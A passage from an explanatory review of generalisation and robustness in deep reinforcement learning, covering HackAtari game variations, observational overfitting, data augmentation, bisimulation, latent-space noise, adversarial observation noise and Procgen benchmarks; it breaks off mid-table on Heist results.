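Training with some parameters varied can partly protect a policy against changes in others. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this by varying Hopper's friction, damping and joint inertia while keeping the torso mass at 6. The resulting policy coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training varied the mass too. Other studies could usefully copy this test, because it imitates a designer failing to anticipate a change. The change was still mild, since the mass was already a parameter of the simulator and changed smoothly. Simulating a loose joint, a snagged cable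 or a motor that responds late would require new equations.

A standard sweep that varies only gravity and motor strength can miss a weakness in domain randomisation. In the overlapping tasks, domain randomisation does as well as appending the known context. The weakness appears only when the experiment also includes reversed motors, by adding a parameter for the sign of the motor's response. Biedenkapp lists other factors that most studies leave out, including battery charge and wear, which change during an episode as a result of the agent's own actions, and traffic rules, which change at a border while the physics stays the same.

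## Experiments that alter what the agent sees

A trained agent's score can fall to zero when a game's colours change, although people usually adapt at once. The same can happen when the rules change, even if the new rules make the game easier, so colour changes and rule changes need separate tests.

### Recoloured and simplified Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. Most variations should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so a lower score is unlikely to be due to a harder game.

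The experiment used six agents that learn from pixels: PPO, DQN, three relatives of DQN, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions, and then played 32 variations of 17 games without further training. The table shows typical scores before and after a change for two of the agents and for human players.

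| Game and change | Kind of change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | Picture | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | Picture | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | Picture | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | not tested |
| River Raid: new colours | Picture | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | not tested |
| Pong: opponent often stands still | Rules | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
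| Freeway: all cars stopped | Rules | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | Rules | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | Rules | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies static | Rules | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | not tested |

The effect of a new colour depends on which objects it is applied to. In Breakout, red bricks barely affected PPO, but a red paddle and ball left it unable to play. In River Raid, both agents did worse with the new colours than a random policy, which scored 1,476.

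In Pong, PPO relied on the opponent's paddle to track the ball. The paddle follows the ball in the original game, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the opponent. HackAtari freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. PPO then went from winning almost every point to losing most of them, even though the ball stayed in full view and moved as before. Maps of the pixels that influence such an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so they don't reveal this dependence.

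The results for Kangaroo are harder to interpret. Players score by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prefer killing enemies to rescuing the baby. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer but also removes the agents' usual source of points. Their score of zero shows that they hadn't learned the rest of the task, which is a different failure from misinterpreting the altered screen.

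For the human comparison, 160 people completed an online study, and the analysis included 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Average scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of 15 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games.

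This comparison favours people in several ways. People could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' weights were frozen. They always played the variation last, so practice may explain part of their improvement. They were also beginners, with much more room to improve than the agents. After the colour change in Boxing, PPO played about as well as the people did. These differences don't explain why an agent would lose 99% of its score when a colour changes, but a fairer test would randomise the order of play and count only each person's first episode.

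Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts, and that testing agents only in their training environments hides this. The evidence for fragility is strong, although the Star Gunner result shows that agents sometimes benefit from a simplification. The evidence for shortcuts is weaker outside Pong. A network that never relied on a misleading cue can still fail on an unfamiliar picture because its output for that picture is arbitrary.

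They also tested PPO agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. One version, which replaces each object with a plain mask, scored 96 in Boxing whether or not the player was red, and about 7,900 in River Raid with either set of colours. Every object-based agent still scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies. Removing colour from the input makes the agent robust to colour changes but doesn't teach it other ways to score.

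### Atari modes and altered game states

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling ran an earlier test in 2018, using the alternative game modes on the original Atari cartridges. They trained DQN on the default modes of four games and tested it on other modes, such as a version of Freeway with different traffic. The agents transferred poorly, though standard regularisation, such as penalising large weights, helped. Most of these modes change the rules, and Blüml and colleagues point out that the modes make the games more complex. A low score could therefore be due to a harder game as well as a poor policy, so HackAtari concentrates on simplifications.

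A third kind of test keeps the graphics and rules and changes only the state of the game. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Amidar, a game in which the player scores by travelling along the segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. In one example, they filled in a single segment before the game began. The trained agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left the player closer to completing the level.

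The researchers also moved the player's starting position, shifted or removed enemies, filled in up to four segments, and added a new segment. The agent, an improved form of DQN, did worst when it started somewhere new or found segments already filled. It often stood still until an enemy caught it. It also overestimated its future reward in all the unfamiliar states, and the overestimates were largest where it scored worst.

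Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each altered game to check that the game could be learned. In four of the five conditions, these agents earned between 74% and 94% of the original agent's usual reward. With enemies removed, the new agent earned only 14%, although the game should have been easier. Training probably failed in that condition, so the figure doesn't measure how well an agent could have done there.

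The training game always began in the same position, and its enemies followed a fixed timetable, so an agent that settled into one route would see only a small fraction of the possible states. Consistent with this explanation, the most effective remedy was to have agents take 50 random actions at the start of each training episode. These agents earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games. A smaller network also helped, but training until the score stopped rising made performance in altered states slightly worse.

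### Observational overfitting

In 2019, Song and colleagues used the term *observational overfitting* for a policy's reliance on features of the observation that happened to accompany reward in training but are irrelevant to the task. In the video game Sonic, for example, the background scrolls and a timer runs as the character advances. A network can use either to track its progress, and then fail in a level with different scenery.

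A calculation shows why training doesn't prevent this. Suppose the right action is a = s, where s is the position of a target. The agent sees two numbers, x₁ = s and x₂ = θs, the second of which describes the background. In training θ is always 1, so the two numbers are identical. A linear policy a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is therefore perfect in training whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent that starts from zero updates both weights equally and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5.

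| Test background | Policy's action | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Moves as in training (θ = 1) | s | s |
| Stands still (θ = 0) | 0.5s | s |
| Moves the other way (θ = −1) | 0 | s |

The policy's error on a still background grows with the number of background features that moved with the target in training. With nine such features, each of the ten inputs gets a weight of 0.1, so when the background is still, the policy's action is only a tenth of what it should be. More training on the same background can't help, because the training error is already zero.

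Varying θ during training can rule out policies that work only for some values of θ. If half of the training episodes have θ = 1 and half have θ = −1, a perfect policy needs both w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1. The only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which works for every θ. Most remedies try to supply this variety artificially.

### Benchmarks with visual distractions

Two benchmarks test how agents perform when what they see changes in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots with a maximum score of 1,000 per episode. The Distracting Control Suite (2021) adds video backgrounds, changes the robot's colours and moves the camera. Its easiest level uses 4 background videos and its hardest uses 60, with larger changes of colour and viewpoint. The distractions can stay fixed for an episode or change continuously. Agents may also train with distractions, in which case the test measures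 how well they learn despite them as well as how well they transfer to new backgrounds.

In the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang introduced in 2020, agents train in the plain simulator and are then tested with random colours or video backgrounds. The easy video level replaces only the distant background, while the hard level also replaces the floor. Hansen, Su and Wang reported in 2021 that on the walking task an agent trained with random image shifts averaged about 680 on the easy level and about 100 on the hard one. Their own method, SVEA, averaged about 820 and 380, so its score still fell by more than half when the floor was also replaced.

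### Crops, shifts and stronger augmentation

*Data augmentation* alters training images in ways that shouldn't affect the right action. RAD and DrQ, two methods from 2020, showed that simple changes work well. DrQ adds a four-pixel border to each 84 × 84 image and cuts out a random 84 × 84 window, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction.

Random shifts help because the last layers of a typical image network have separate weights for each location. If a robot appears three pixels further left, the network processes it with different weights, which may have had little training. Shifting the images trains those weights to produce the same output wherever the robot appears, and discourages the network from memorising individual images. DrQ also averages its value estimates over several shifted copies of an image, which makes the training targets less noisy.

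However, a shifted picture still has the same colours and background. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that augmentation works only if the changes made in training cover those in the test. A designer who expects new backgrounds can blend training images with unrelated photographs, but such strong changes often make Q-learning unstable.

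The instability comes from the training target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′). Suppose two actions are equally good, and augmenting the next image adds an error of +2 or −2 to each estimate with equal probability. At least one error is positive three times out of four, so the larger estimate is too high by 1 on average. Later updates carry this excess back to the estimates for earlier states. If the errors never shrink, the total excess is γ/(1−γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99.

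SVEA computes the target from the next image without strong augmentation, then trains the network to predict that target from both the ordinary and the strongly augmented current image. In the example, the target no longer contains the random error, but the network still has to give the same value to both pictures.

Raileanu and colleagues described a related problem with PPO in 2020. PPO compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability when the agent took it. Suppose the agent chose "left" with probability 0.9 after seeing the original image, and the same network gives "left" a probability of 0.3 on the augmented image. If the update uses the augmented image, the probability of "left" appears to have fallen by a factor of three before any learning has happened. They instead run the ordinary update on original images and add a penalty when the network's outputs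 differ between the original and augmented images.

Some augmentations don't suit the task. Randomising colours removes information the agent needs in a game where red keys open red doors. Mirroring an image without also swapping the "left" and "right" actions teaches the agent to move the wrong way, and covering random patches can hide a small ball. To choose an augmentation, the designer therefore needs to know which features don't matter.

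### Representations that keep only what predicts reward

Another approach is to learn which features matter. It often starts from the *block MDP*, a model that Du and colleagues introduced in 2019. In this model, a small hidden state produces a rich observation, and no observation can come from two different states. One pose of the walking robot might produce thousands of images with different floors, but each image comes from only one pose. A perfect decoder could therefore discard the floor without losing any information about the pose.

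*Bisimulation* defines what such a decoder may discard. Two situations are equivalent if they give the same reward now and lead to equivalent situations next. For a fixed policy, a graded version measures the distance between situations i and j as

d(i, j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ·W(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)

W is the average distance between the possible next situations, paired so that this average is as small as possible. If two images show the same pose on different floors, their rewards and later poses match, so their distance is 0. If one robot is about to trip and will earn 1 less than the other at the next step but the same afterwards, the distance is 0.99 for γ = 0.99, even if their images look nearly identical. *Deep Bisimulation for Control* (2020) trains an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, so that distances between these lists match d.

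The distance also limits how much the policy's value can differ between two situations, so merging situations at distance 0 is harmless. However, if the agent has never found a reward, every reward in its data is 0 and d = 0 satisfies the equation for every pair. The encoder may then merge all situations, including ones it will need to tell apart later. The encoder also has no basis for choosing the target over the background if the two always move together in its training images, as in the linear example, because both give exactly the same distances. Training in several environments can reveal the difference, because only the true features keep the same relationship with reward.

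### Noise in the latent space

Zelezetsky and colleagues proposed varying the encoder's output, called the *latent vector*, instead of the image. They first studied how visual changes affect this vector. They trained an agent in a simple platform game, froze its encoder, and then changed the background, added characters that looked like the agent, or altered the agent's appearance.

They described the results with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the latent vectors varied most during training. In all three tests, the new images mostly moved the latent vectors further along these directions. The first ten accounted for 85% to 96% of the squared shift in the average vector. The policy was therefore receiving unusual values of familiar features, and it could be trained on such values without new images.

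Their method, *latent space perturbation* (LSP), adds noise along these directions during training:

ẑ = z + Σ pᵢ·√λᵢ·εᵢ·vᵢ

z is the latent vector, vᵢ is one of the main directions, λᵢ is the variance along it in training and εᵢ is a standard normal random number. The factor pᵢ sets the strength. With pᵢ = 0.9, a direction with a standard deviation of 2 receives noise of 1.8, and a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 receives noise of only 0.09. Ordinary noise of size 1 in every direction would be too weak for the first and would swamp the second. In their experiments, such uniform noise made the agent worse than no noise at all.

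LSP raised the peak return in the altered platform game by up to 20% over PPO. In five Procgen games, PPO with LSP was compared with nine other methods, including RAD, DrQ and SVEA. PPO with LSP beat plain PPO in all five games and scored highest in BigFish. CTRL was clearly better in Heist, RAD also did very well in Jumper, and SGQN about equalled PPO with LSP in Plunder. On a robot door-opening task, adding LSP to Soft Actor-Critic raised the average reward from about 13 to about 20. LSP reduced training speed by about 9%.

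Several things weaken the comparison. The best noise strength and schedule differed from game to game, and Zelezetsky and colleagues report learning curves but no exact final scores or significance tests. SVEA and some other baselines were built for continuous control, so Procgen may not suit them. Procgen levels also differ in layout, not just appearance. LSP's advantage shrank when the test inverted all colours or combined several changes, because these moved the latent vectors in directions in which they had hardly varied during training.

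### Worst-case observation noise

Worst-case noise is a tiny change to the observation chosen to harm the agent as much as possible, whereas a new background is a large change that nobody chose to harm it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this noise with the *state-adversarial MDP*, which adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary picks ν(s) from B(s), the agent acts according to π(a | ν(s)), and the environment transitions from the true state s. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the adversary changes the transitions and the agent sees the true state.

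In an ordinary MDP, some policy without memory is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that a state-adversarial MDP may have no such policy. Their example has three states in a ring, and the agent can either stay or move to the next one. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time. The table gives the discounted return from each state under the worst adversary, with γ = 0.99.

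| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The ordinary best policy earns nothing because the adversary always shows it a state that calls for the wrong action. No policy without memory is best from every starting state. To be best from states 2 and 3, a policy would have to earn 100 from each, which requires staying there whatever the adversary shows. The adversary can show the same observations in state 1, so the policy would also stay in state 1 and earn 0, while the coin-flipping policy earns 50 from that state. A designer who knows how likely each starting state is can still choose the policy that earns the most on average. If all three are equally likely, always staying earns an average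 of 66.7 and flipping a coin earns 50.

### Training against worst-case noise

If small changes to the observation hardly affect the agent's actions, an adversary has little to exploit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of value is at most

2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max · D

R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D is the largest change in action probabilities that the adversary can cause, measured as half the L1 distance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 19,802, while the most an agent can lose is 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.5%. In practice, the bound is useful as the motivation for a training penalty. The algorithm searches B(s) for the observation that changes the action most, and penalises that change. PPO with this penalty is called SA-PPO.

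On a simulated humanoid, SA-PPO scored 6,624 without noise and 6,074 under the strongest attack tested, while PPO fell from 5,271 to 884. Feeding PPO harmful observations in half of the training steps, the most obvious augmentation against an adversary, produced an agent that scored only 234 even without noise. On Hopper, the same procedure lowered the noise-free score from 3,168 to 174.

The Atari experiments allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range, which is too little to see. With these changes, DQN went from winning every point in Pong to losing every point. SA-DQN, trained with the corresponding penalty, still won every point. Its training method can also certify an action, which means proving that no permitted change to the image would make the agent choose a different one. The share of actions certified was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98% in Bank Heist and 47.5% in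 Road Runner.

Certifying every action in an episode guarantees the score for that episode, but one uncertified action can lead the agent into unchecked states. Later methods, such as Kumar, Levine and Feizi's policy smoothing (2021), instead add random noise to the observations and derive a guarantee for the average return. A certificate for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel covers none of HackAtari's colour changes, which are far larger.

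### Random and worst-case noise of the same size

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found stronger disturbances by training a second agent to choose them, much as RARL trains an adversary to choose forces. The table gives ordinary PPO's scores under these disturbances and under random noise, with both held to the same limit for each sensor reading.

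| Task | Limit per reading | No noise | Random noise | Worst noise found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

Random noise lowered Ant's score by 7%, while adversarially chosen noise of the same size made it walk backwards. A linear calculation explains much of the difference. Suppose an action depends equally on d readings, and each can shift by up to ε. Random errors partly cancel, so their typical combined effect is about √(d/3)·ε. An adversary can push every reading in the harmful direction, for an effect of d·ε. The ratio is √(3d), or about 18 for Ant's 111 readings. The adversary can also push the same way at every step. Performance under random sensor noise is therefore a very poor predictor of worst-case performance.

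The same study then alternated between training agents and training adversaries, as RARL does. It also gave some agents a memory, because a fixed adversary turns the problem into a POMDP, in which past observations help reveal the true state. For each kind of agent, the table shows the one with median robustness from 21 training runs.

| Agent | Ant, no noise | Ant, worst found | HalfCheetah, no noise | HalfCheetah, worst found |
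|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Trained against adversary | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| The same, with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| The same, with memory and SA-PPO's penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone gave little protection, and training against the adversary was not enough on Ant. Adding SA-PPO's penalty to this training gave the best worst-case score on all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the two methods address different weaknesses. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and training against the adversary improves the strategy itself, for example by leaving more room for error.

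The "worst found" scores are upper limits on the true worst case, since a better search might find a more harmful attack. On Ant, for example, the strongest earlier attack reduced PPO's score to 268, while the learned adversary reduced it to −872. Robustness can also lower scores when there is no adversary. With random noise on HalfCheetah, SA-PPO lost almost nothing but scored only 3,619, while ordinary PPO scored 5,486. Someone who expects only ordinary sensor errors of this size would do better with PPO.

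## Benchmarks with unseen levels

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, such as a robot's mass or the colour of a paddle. Benchmarks that use *procedural generation* change many things together. A program builds each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the objects, the background and the timing of enemies. A given seed always produces the same level, and the number of possible levels is almost unlimited. Experimenters can therefore train an agent on some seeds and test it on others.

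### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test agents on unseen levels. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. The coin gives the only reward, and touching an obstacle ends the episode. Because the coin is always at the right end, the score doesn't show whether a policy seeks coins or just runs right. This ambiguity matters in research on goal misgeneralisation.

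The researchers trained some PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, from which they drew about 2 million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and its weights stayed fixed during the test. The researchers compared a small three-layer image network from early Atari work with the deeper one used in IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

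| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network improved much faster as the number of training levels grew.

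Cobbe and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting, using 500 training levels. Penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network (dropout), normalising its internal signals and covering random patches of the image all raised the score on new levels. Combining several of them helped only slightly more than the best one alone. The largest gains came from making the agent's behaviour more random, either by replacing some of its actions with random ones or by increasing PPO's entropy bonus. However, these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others.

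The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize to new ones depends strongly on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 cells around it, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes still solved 87% of new ones, and the gap between training and new mazes disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

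### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games, including CoinRun. Each game gives the agent a 64 × 64 colour image and 15 possible actions. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem, and in Miner, a robot digs for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. To build a maze, the generator starts with walls between all cells and removes them in random order, skipping any wall between two cells that a path already connects. This leaves exactly one route between any two cells.

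Procgen has two difficulty settings, each with a recommended protocol.

| Setting | Training levels | Training steps | Approximate cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 25 million | 3 GPU-hours |
| Hard | 500 | 200 million | 24 GPU-hours |

In both settings, the test draws levels from the generator's full range. To average over games with different scoring, researchers convert each return R to

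(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of a policy trained with a blank screen. In easy Maze, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so a return of 8 is normalized to 0.6. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10, so an R_min of 5 means that an agent can solve half of the easy mazes without seeing anything.

Agents trained on 100 to 100,000 hard levels overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training and unseen levels. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough, although in most of machine learning a larger training set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the levels' varying difficulty, because skills learned on easier levels help with harder ones.

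On Procgen, larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. The researchers widened the IMPALA network by factors of 2 and 4, which multiplied the number of weights by about 4 and 16. The small Atari network almost completely failed to learn. But in Witty and colleagues' Amidar experiments, a smaller network generalised better. The difference may be due to variety, since a small network can fit Amidar's single level, while Procgen has hundreds.

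### How agents memorise levels

If episodes last 100 steps on average, an agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps attempts each level an average of 1,250 times. Each time the mouse finds the cheese, PPO makes the actions that led there more likely when the same images appear. Any feature that identifies the maze, such as its background or an unusual wall, can therefore become the cue for a memorised route. The agent gets the same reward whether it follows a memorised route or works one out from the walls.

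Agents can memorise training levels even when the visual cues are hidden. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and cheese were invisible. Such an agent can find out which maze it is in by bumping into walls, then follow the route it has memorised. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones.

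Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a policy network's internal features Z reveal about the level L. Their measure is the mutual information I(Z; L). It is 0 if the features give no clue to the level, and ln n if they always identify which of n equally frequent levels the agent is in. They prove that

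generalisation gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / n)

where D is twice the largest possible value of a state. For a game worth at most 10 points, D is 20. If the features identify every level, the bound is 4.6 points with 200 levels and 0.9 with 10,000. In Zisselman and colleagues' tests, PPO's actual gap in Maze with 200 levels was 3.5.

Part of the level information comes from the way PPO learns. Besides the policy, PPO trains a value estimate, and the two often share most of their network. Garcin and colleagues give the example of a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. The robot can decide whether to reject a part by knowing only whether it is defective, but to predict its return, it must also know how many parts are left, which differs from level to level. Training the value estimate therefore pushes features that identify the level into the shared layers. When Garcin and colleagues gave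 the policy and the value estimate separate networks in Procgen, the level information in the policy's features fell by 20%. PPO with separate networks also outperformed PPO with a shared network that had four times as many weights.

### More exploration during training

A policy may also overfit because it settles into one route and sees few other states, as in Amidar. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) tested whether more varied experience helps. They trained DQN agents, which learn from a *replay buffer* of stored experience, on 40 starting situations in a small grid with four rooms. The buffer was large enough to keep all of an agent's experience. The probability of a random action fell to its final level over the first 50,000 steps in some runs and over as many as 500,000 in others.

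They then tested the agents on 40 *reachable* situations, in which the agent started elsewhere in a training grid, and on 40 *unreachable* ones, in which the doorways had also moved. More exploration hardly changed the training return, but it improved the test return in both cases. An agent that explores enough can practise all the reachable situations during training, which explains the improvement there. The improvement in unreachable situations is harder to explain, because no action in the training grids moves a doorway.

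In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) suggest an explanation using a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different colour. Along the best routes, the colour alone determines the right action. For example, the agent always has to move down when the background is red. If the agent first wanders into other arms, it also has to move left, right or up when the background is red. The colour no longer predicts the action, so the policy has to use the agent's position.

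The Explore-Go method starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, up to a limit K. PPO then takes over and learns only from the rest of the episode. In the cross-shaped grid, with K = 8 and random moves as the exploratory steps, the agent did significantly better than ordinary PPO on backgrounds of a new colour. Random actions at the start of each episode had also been the most effective remedy in Amidar.

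The results in Procgen were much weaker. Weltevrede and colleagues set K to 200 and trained a separate exploration policy, which earned rewards for finding unfamiliar images. Test scores showed no clear difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games. They were possibly better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja. In the three games where scores seemed to improve, other objects move on their own, so even an agent that stays put reaches new states. The researchers suspect that their exploration policy didn't explore well. Exploratory steps also count towards the training budget, so their PPO agent had less experience to learn from than the baseline.

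### Exploration at test time

An agent can also explore when it gets stuck in a new level. Zisselman and colleagues' method, ExpGen, builds on the epistemic POMDP, in which an agent in a new level is uncertain which environment it is in. They first trained a policy to explore without any reward from the game. Its reward at each step was the logarithm of the distance between the current image and one of the most similar earlier images in the episode, so it received more reward for visiting places that looked new.

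This policy generalised far better than policies trained on the game's own reward. With 200 training levels, its score fell by 1.7% on new mazes, while the score of an ordinary policy fell by 38.8%. The falls were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner. A likely reason is that the way to explore a maze doesn't depend on where the cheese is, so there is less to memorise.

ExpGen combines the exploration policy with ten policies trained on the game's reward. If enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploration policy for a few steps and then checks the ten policies again. The number of steps is random, which stops the agent from cycling between two places.

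The table shows average test returns over ten runs with the easy protocol. IDAAC, an earlier method, uses separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, and it discourages features irrelevant to the task. ExpGen can train its ten policies with either PPO or IDAAC.

| Game | Blank-screen policy (R_min) | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
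| Maze | 5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| BigFish | 1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Exploration helped most in Maze and Heist, where the agent has to find a route. In BigFish and Plunder, almost all the improvement came from IDAAC. ExpGen with IDAAC had the best average over all 16 games, though other methods scored higher in some. Every method did badly in Dodgeball, where the maximum score is 19.

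Zisselman and colleagues also tried a single policy trained on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward. It did better than PPO in Maze but worse than ExpGen. However, ExpGen needs eleven networks, so if each trains for the full 25 million steps, it uses eleven times as much experience as one PPO agent. Zisselman and colleagues also warn that exploring at test time is unsafe where one wrong action can be disastrous.

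*A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) also reports large gains, but under a different protocol. It trains two PPO agents together. Each agent passes its training images through its own encoder and the other agent's. It learns to choose the same actions with either encoder, while making the other agent's choices differ between encoders. The agents trained on 500 levels of eight hard games for 50 million steps, a quarter of the recommended number, with three seeds. Their average test return was about 5.5, compared with 2.9 for PPO.

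These figures are averages over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final performance. They also average raw returns across games with different scoring scales. BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70% of the improvement, while performance barely improved on Dodgeball and declined on CaveFlyer.

### Random play as a reference point

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, September 2026) argues that researchers should compare such scores with a *random floor*, the return of a policy that picks every action at random on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of eight easy games, with six runs of 8 million steps per game, split between two image networks. He then tested each trained policy on 100 new levels in two ways.

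A PPO policy assigns a probability to each of the 15 actions. *Sampled* evaluation picks actions at random with these probabilities, as in training. *Greedy* evaluation always picks the most probable action. The table compares their returns on new levels.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
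| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained networks scored five times the floor with sampled actions and about half the floor with greedy ones. Greedy actions scored higher in FruitBot and in most BossFight runs, so no single correction converts between sampled and greedy scores.

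Greedy actions can do worse than random play because the agent may get stuck where its policy gives two actions nearly equal probabilities. Suppose a policy chooses "right" with probability 51% in one cell of a corridor and "left" with probability 51% in the next. With greedy actions, the agent moves back and forth between the two cells until it reaches the time limit, while sampled actions soon take it elsewhere.

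The cause could also be that a move's probability is split among equivalent actions. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move the player left. If each has a probability of 20% and "up" has 25%, the greedy choice is "up", even though the total probability of moving left is 60%. Keshari tested this by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. Returns stayed below the floor in Miner and Heist, so getting stuck is the more likely cause. The test isn't conclusive, because some actions are equivalent only in certain states.

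The floor also changes how to interpret a generalisation gap. Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps and got these results with sampled actions.

| | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
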